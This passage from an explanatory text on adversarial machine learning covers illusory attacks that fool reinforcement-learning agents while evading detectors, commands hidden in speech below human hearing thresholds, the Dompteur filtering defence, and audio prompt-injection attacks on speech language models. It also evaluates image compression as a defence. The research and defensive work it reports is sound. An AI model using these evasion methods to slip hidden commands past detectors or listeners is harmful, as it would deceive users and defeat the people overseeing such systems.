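An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, which reduces the reward to 0. But the agent then sees state 1 two thirds of the time instead of one third, and a defender who counts how often each state appears will notice. A perfect illusory attacker always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, but shows state 1 only half the time when the true state is 2. The agent still sees state 1 one third of the time, as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly only when it sees state 2 and the true state is 2. This happens one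 third of the time and earns a reward of 0.5, so the average reward is 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues report the same averages of 1 without an attack, 0 under the ordinary attack and 1/6 under the illusory attack.

The attacker can also choose something in between:

| How often the attacker disguises state 2 | How often the agent sees state 1 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.167 | 0 |
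| 60% | 40% | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | 0.231 |

The paper gives a KL divergence of about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, but its own definition yields 0.231. Its example assumes that the agent cannot see its rewards while working. An agent that could see them would soon notice that they averaged 1/6 instead of 1.

### Tests with software and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. Their detector learned what ordinary observations look like, scored how unusual each new one was, and kept a running total of the excess. They set its threshold for a false alarm rate of about 3% per episode (one complete run of the task).

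The perfect attack used the symmetry of the tasks. The attacker showed the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, then a simulation of how that mirrored system would respond to the agent's actions. The agent controlled the simulated system well while the real one went wrong. The program that learned the ε-illusory attacks used a penalty whose weight rose whenever the estimated KL divergence exceeded the limit. The table shows the average reward, with the detection rate in brackets.

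| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ordinary attacks did the most damage, but the detector caught nearly all of them. The ε-illusory attacks did almost as much damage in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and considerably less in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The researchers adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so these attacks depended on knowledge of the defence. A different detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, for example, episodes under ε-illusory attack never raised an alarm, while 3.1% of unattacked episodes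 did, so a defender could notice the drop in alarms over many episodes.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of two of the tasks to ten people. Participants first watched an unattacked system and then said whether each new video showed the same system. They answered "no" for 81.4% of videos with one ordinary attack and 83.3% with another, but for only 32.4% with an ε-illusory attack and 34.2% with no attack. The d′ is therefore about −0.05 for the illusory attack and about 1.3 for the first ordinary attack.

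The study is weak evidence that people cannot see illusory attacks at all. Participants wrongly rejected a third of the ordinary videos, some clips were only ten frames long, and each kind of attack received at most 120 judgements, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of around 10 percentage points. It does show that the ordinary attacks were much easier to spot than the illusory ones.

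### How evidence accumulates

KL divergence limits what any detector can achieve, including one that nobody has invented yet. Let α be the false alarm rate and β the rate of missed attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite the standard result

α ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / β] ≤ KL.

The left side is the KL divergence between the detector's outputs, alarm or no alarm, with and without an attack. It cannot exceed the KL divergence between the data with and without an attack, because a detector cannot add to the difference already in the data.

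A simpler bound follows from it. Call the left side D. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which gives e^(−D/2) ≤ √[α(1 − β)] + √[(1 − α)β]. Squaring both sides and using (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) gives e^(−D) ≤ 2[α(1 − β) + (1 − α)β], which is at most 2(α + β). Since D is no greater than KL,

α + β ≥ ½ e^(−KL).

When KL is 0, a detector's two error rates, α and β, must add up to 1 but need not be equal. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both must be ½, which is a common mistake. A detector that never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, and one that rejects 5% of inputs at random has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. In their own CartPole results, the detector raised an alarm in 3.2% of unattacked episodes and 3.1% of episodes with a perfect illusory attack, so α is 0.032 and β is 0.969.

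KL divergences add up across independent observations. If each step contributes 0.01, the total is 1 after 100 steps, and α + β cannot be less than about 0.18. After 500 steps, the total is 5 and this lower bound falls to about 0.003. An attack that is almost undetectable in one step may therefore be easy to detect over a long period.

The actual errors can be higher than the bound. In the two-state example, an attacker who disguises state 2 in 60% of cases contributes just under 0.01 per episode. The defender's best test is to count how often the agent sees state 1 and raise an alarm if the count is too high. After 100 episodes, the expected count is 33 without an attack and 40 with one, and the two error rates add up to about 49%. After 500 episodes, the expected counts are 167 and 200, and the error rates add up to 12%, falling to about 0.2% after 2,000 episodes.

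A detector that judges each input separately cannot use evidence that accumulates across inputs. A defender who keeps records can add up the log-ratios over many inputs from the same source and compare the total with a threshold. The ε in an illusory attack applies to one whole episode, so the evidence still grows if the attacker repeats the attack. To keep the total at ε over 100 episodes, the attacker must limit each one to ε/100 or use a perfect illusory attack, which leaves no evidence in the observations however often the attacker repeats it.

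Pooling also requires a score that differs between ordinary and attacked inputs. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 compared whole sets of pictures instead of single ones, but it could not tell attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from unaltered ones even with a set of 10,000.

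## Filters that remove what people cannot perceive

A defender can filter every input, deleting whatever a person could not perceive and giving the model only what is left. A detector, by contrast, rejects suspicious inputs and passes the rest on unchanged. After filtering, a perturbation in the deleted part has no effect, and any that survives should be noticeable. Sound is a good test of this idea because music compression software already contains a detailed model of what people cannot hear.

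### Hearing thresholds and masking

A recording is a mixture of frequencies, each with a strength in decibels (dB). Adding 10 dB multiplies the energy by 10, and adding 20 dB multiplies it by 100. The absolute hearing threshold is the lowest strength at which people can hear a frequency in an otherwise silent room. It is much higher for very low and very high frequencies than for those in between.

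Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing. In frequency masking, a loud tone hides weaker tones at nearby frequencies. Someone who can hear a 1,100 Hz tone at 5 dB in silence might need it to be at 40 dB while a 1,000 Hz tone plays at 60 dB. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides a weaker one at the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, to a lesser extent, just before. MP3 compression calculates these thresholds for each short stretch of a recording and saves space by discarding detail that listeners would not hear.

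### Hiding a command in a recording

An attacker can use the same calculation to decide where to put a perturbation. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used it against Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). In one example, a person hears a sentence about the cost of a Disney project, while Kaldi transcribes the audio as "I am a space invader coming for you."

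The attacker knows the whole recogniser and uses its gradients to alter the raw recording. At each step, the program compares the total change so far with the hearing threshold at every moment and frequency. The change may exceed the threshold by up to a tolerance, λ. The program makes the next change smaller where the total is close to this limit and adds nothing where the total is already over it. It also looks for the timing at which the hidden words best fit the sounds already in the recording.

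The word error rate, which measures success, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the attacker wants "send secret financial report" and the recogniser writes "send a secret final report", the recogniser has inserted one word and substituted another, so the rate is two out of four, or 50%. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. The table shows averages for speech after 500 steps.

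| Tolerance (λ) | Word error rate for the hidden text | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing model | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

Even with no tolerance, some noise stayed above the threshold, partly because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring ones. Longer searches worked better. With a tolerance of 40 dB and up to 5,000 steps, 98 of 100 attempts on speech produced exactly the text the attacker wanted.

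Twenty-two listeners transcribed the original recordings with an error rate of 12.59% and the altered ones with an error rate of 12.61%, and none of them made out a hidden command. In a separate test, 30 people compared the sound quality of altered recordings with that of the originals and usually rated the originals higher, so the attack did not hide all of the noise.

Schönherr and colleagues also tried converting the altered recordings to MP3 first. The conversion garbled the hidden command, but Kaldi, which had not been trained on MP3 audio, still did not recover the original words. They predicted that retraining Kaldi on MP3s would only move the weakness into the range people can hear.

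### Dompteur

Three of the five researchers then helped turn that prediction into a defence. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, describe a version of Kaldi that processes a recording as follows (the name is French for "tamer"):

1. Cut the recording into short frames and calculate the strength S of every frequency in each frame.
2. Use the hearing model to calculate the threshold H for the same frames and frequencies.
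3. Delete every component for which S ≤ H + Φ, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Delete everything below 200 hertz or above 7,000 hertz. This is the band-pass filter.
5. Pass the rest to a recogniser that has been trained from scratch on filtered speech.

Here Φ is a margin in decibels, not the normal-curve function used in certificates. Suppose three components of a frame have strengths of 60, 35 and 20 dB, and their thresholds are 10, 30 and 25 dB. With Φ = 0, the filter deletes only the third. With Φ = 12, the second would have to exceed 42 dB to be kept, so the filter deletes it too, although a person could hear it.

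Retraining matters because ordinary recognisers use sounds that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave filtered speech to unmodified Kaldi, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur with Φ = 0 had an error rate of 6.10% with the psychoacoustic filter and 6.33% without it, so it had mostly learned to recognise speech without the inaudible sounds.

The band-pass filter alone lowered the error rate on ordinary speech from 5.90% to 5.55%. This gain may partly be luck, because the researchers tried many cut-off frequencies, trained three models for each and reported the best result on the test recordings. With the band-pass filter, the error rate was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. The researchers recommend a margin of at least 12 against an attacker with full knowledge, and report that this raises the error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points.

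Unlike most of the defences described so far, Dompteur is meant to make successful attacks audible. Its designers accept that some attacks will succeed, and they set no limit on the size of the perturbation because an attacker can always replace the recording with a spoken command. The filter calculates the thresholds from the recording it receives, so it does not need the original input.

### An attacker with no limit on the change

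Eisenhofer and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle and gave the attacker the model, its training data and the filter. The attacker tried to alter 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, so that the model would transcribe them as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the attacker tried four step sizes, with up to 2,000 steps each, and kept the successful version with the least noise.

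The noise measure was the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the original speech with that of the perturbation in each 16-millisecond segment and averages the results in decibels. At 0 dB the two have equal energy, and at −10 dB the perturbation has ten times the energy of the speech.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack with psychoacoustic hiding | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
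| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add an average of 24.33 dB of perturbation. This is the difference between the first row (8.71 dB before rounding) and the row for Φ = 12 (−15.62 dB), so it compares 37 successful attacks with only two. The difference is about 16 dB at Φ = 9, where more than half of the attacks succeeded, and about 5 dB at Φ = 0. Even so, both the noise and the number of failures clearly increase with the margin up to 12.

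The original hidden-command attack, which did not account for the filter, never succeeded against Dompteur. The band-pass filter gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it. In a separate test without the psychoacoustic filter, narrower bands made some attacks fail, but successful ones were about equally noisy whichever band the recogniser used. *AudioFool* (2023) explains that an attacker who knows the band can adapt simply by searching only among perturbations within it.

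The failures at high margins are weaker evidence than the added noise. The attack sets the gradient to zero for every component the filter deletes, so it can miss changes that would work if they were larger, as with the networks that ignored faint pixels in handwritten digits. At Φ = 12, the two smaller step sizes produced no successes and the two larger ones produced one each, which is consistent with a search that gets stuck. An attacker could instead calculate the gradient as if the filter let everything through, a method that has worked against image compression. Eisenhofer and colleagues say their attack had converged, but they call for research into new attack strategies.

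### The listening test

To find out whether people hear the difference, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online. Each person listened to six sets of recordings: two of speech, two of music and two of birdsong. A set contained six versions of the same recording:

- the original
- an attack on unmodified Kaldi with psychoacoustic hiding
- attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12
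- a deliberately bad version, noisier than any of the attacks.

Participants rated sound quality from 0 to 100. Which version they heard explained about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the result held for speakers and headphones and for all three kinds of sound. The researchers had picked the recordings on which the attack at Φ = 12 was cleanest, which made the test harder for the defence. But the 77% includes the contrast between the original and the deliberately bad version, so it exaggerates how much the attacks differed.

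Unlike someone using a voice assistant at home, the participants could compare each version with the original and were listening for poor quality. They also gave ratings and were not asked whether an attack had taken place, so the study provides no hit rate, false alarm rate or d′. This matters little at Φ = 12, where the noise in a typical stretch of speech had about 36 times the energy of the words, but more at Φ = 0, where the speech was still louder than the noise.

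An attacker can also choose what audio to hide a command in. When Eisenhofer and colleagues used music, all 50 attacks succeeded at Φ = 0. The average ratio of music to noise was 26.4 dB, about 3 dB higher than in attacks on unmodified Kaldi that did not try to hide the noise. At Φ = 12, only 3 of 50 succeeded, and the music was still slightly louder than the noise. The researchers say that the ratio makes music recordings seem cleaner than they sound because the loudness of music varies so much, and that these recordings sounded about as distorted as the others.

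### Attacks that people hear but do not stop

A stronger filter makes the system less accurate for every user. With the band-pass filter on, raising Φ from nothing to 14 increases wrong words from about 56 per thousand to 78, roughly 40%. A company would have to accept the extra errors every day to guard against attacks that may be rare.

In return, the company gets a defence that relies on a person to notice the attack. Dompteur raises no alarm and transcribes the attacker's command like any other. If the device controls a front door and nobody is home, the loudness of the noise makes no difference. People at home may be too busy to notice it, like some participants in the study of inattention described earlier. Those who hear the noise may blame a bad connection, because they still can't make out the hidden command. Eisenhofer and colleagues hope that later systems will force attackers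 to change a recording so much that people hear the command itself. Then the label oracle and the recogniser would give the same transcription, and the input would no longer be an adversarial example.

The hearing model can also be wrong for a particular listener. It describes average hearing, but people lose sensitivity to high frequencies as they age. It also relies on an assumed playback volume, because the software cannot detect the actual one. Schönherr and colleagues set the loudest component of every recording at 95 dB. If someone plays the recording much more softly, components that the model classifies as audible may fall below the threshold in quiet, and the filter will keep sounds that nobody hears. A margin above zero allows for some of this error, which is another reason to accept its drawbacks.

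The most serious gap is that audible changes can sound normal. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues change the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding noise. They use a speech generator to produce the same words in nearly the same voice, and search for a version that a recogniser transcribes incorrectly. The attacker sees only the recogniser's transcriptions. A genetic algorithm first repeatedly combines and varies the most promising versions. The search then refines the best one by estimating the gradient from small random changes.

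The attack succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on average against five recognisers, three of them commercial, and took about 1,160 queries per success. It worked better when the target text sounded like the original sentence. When 168 people transcribed a few of the recordings, their error rate was 4.7% for these attacks, 2.2% for the originals and 18.8% for an older attack that adds noise. They rated the quality of the three groups 3.58, 3.77 and 1.89 out of 5, respectively. A detector designed for noisy attacks did little better than guessing.

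Yu and colleagues did not test the attack on Dompteur, and retraining might have changed which intonations cause errors. But Dompteur limits perturbations that people cannot hear, and this attack relies on changes that people hear and accept. All of the altered speech is as audible as an ordinary voice, so the filter should leave it intact.

An attacker can also remove sound. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) describes attacks that delete the weak frequencies from a recording, so that people still understand it but recognisers fail. Dompteur may have an advantage against these attacks, since its recogniser has already learned to recognise speech without many weak components.

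### Newer speech models

No later published attack appears to target Dompteur specifically, so the main evidence about its strength is its designers' own attack. That evidence also concerns Kaldi, an older kind of recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate statistical model of word sequences. Newer "end-to-end" systems convert sound to text with a single network. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) report in *Beyond Lp clipping* that existing psychoacoustic attacks did not work on end-to-end systems. They built one that did, and 80 of 100 listeners found its recordings less noisy than those of the best earlier attack.

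Hiding perturbations under the hearing threshold still works on other current speech software. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested four leading programs that remove background noise from speech. After each step, its attack projects the perturbation onto the masking threshold by cutting every frequency back to that threshold, as an ordinary attack clips a pixel to its limit. The altered recordings made all four programs produce unintelligible speech. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold with tolerances of 0 to 40 dB, together with an ℓ2 limit.

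Attackers also need their perturbations to survive being played through a loudspeaker. To achieve this, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) combine a hearing model with simulated room echoes in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*.

Attacks on language models that accept speech often use simpler limits. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) caps the amplitude of a short added sound (an ℓ∞ limit) and treats the result as imperceptible. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) reports a single perturbation that works against Qwen2-Audio across many recordings and speakers, with little audible distortion. A filter like Dompteur's might remove some of these sounds, but others may survive because a low-amplitude sound can still be above the hearing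 threshold. If the attacker knows the filter, how well it works would also depend on retraining the model, which takes far more compute for a large language model than for Kaldi.

Other recent attacks resemble Yu and colleagues' more than Schönherr's. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) makes its changes sound like the natural echo of a room. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters internal features of the speech and generates a new recording from them. As with a change of intonation, the changes to the voice do not have to be below the hearing threshold. Recordings designed on a small version of the recogniser Whisper caused a word error rate of about 53% in a large version, and they remained effective against several defences that clean up the input.

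### Compression of images

Image filters have a longer record against attackers who know about them, and have mostly performed poorly. The best known is JPEG compression, which divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. It rounds fine patterns more heavily because people are less sensitive to them.

Suppose JPEG rounds the strength of a fine pattern to the nearest multiple of 40. An attack that gives this pattern a strength of 12 has no effect, because the filter rounds it to 0. An attacker who knows the rounding can raise the strength to 21, which the filter rounds up to 40, nearly doubling the perturbation. The attacker can also move the perturbation into coarser patterns. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can apply the real filter to the picture but ignore the rounding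 when calculating the gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this method to protect personal photographs from being used to train image generators, shifting the perturbation towards the coarse and medium patterns that JPEG keeps.

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps. They compared JPEG with ELIC and HiFiC, two neural networks that compress images. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on photographs from ten easy categories, under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

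| Filter | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker includes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% |

The same four researchers soon published stronger attacks in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). They used photographs from 1,000 categories, and accuracy with JPEG at the same limit fell to 0.24%. Filters that produce realistic pictures did better. When such a filter compresses a picture of a tree, it replaces the exact texture of the leaves with a plausible one, which may cover up the perturbation. For each of three filter designs, the researchers compared versions that put less or more weight on realism.

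| Design | Accuracy, less realistic version | Accuracy, more realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 8.60% | 21.18% |

Making the filter more realistic helped in every case, but even with the best filter, the classifier was right on only 21% of pictures. At a limit of 16/255, no filter kept accuracy above 8%. The researchers argue that the advantage of realistic filters is real and does not come from unhelpful gradients. However, their attacks normally took only ten steps, and they describe better attacks on realistic filters as an open challenge, so even 21% may be too high.

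Compression can still make an attack harder. *DRIFT* (2026) describes printed-style patches that disrupt models controlling robots. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 cut their success rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the attacker's search raised it only to 28.7%. An attacker may also not know the quality setting. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) notes that the first attack designed to survive JPEG required this knowledge, and offers a method that makes perturbations smoother instead.

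These image studies fix the size of the perturbation and count correct answers, so they cannot show whether a filter forces attackers to make visible changes. A test comparable to Eisenhofer and colleagues' test of Dompteur would let the attacker change a picture by any amount, then show people the least noticeable change that succeeded. JPEG might do somewhat better on that test, since it pushes perturbations into coarser patterns that people see more easily. But it would not stop a one-pixel shift, which passes through compression almost unchanged.
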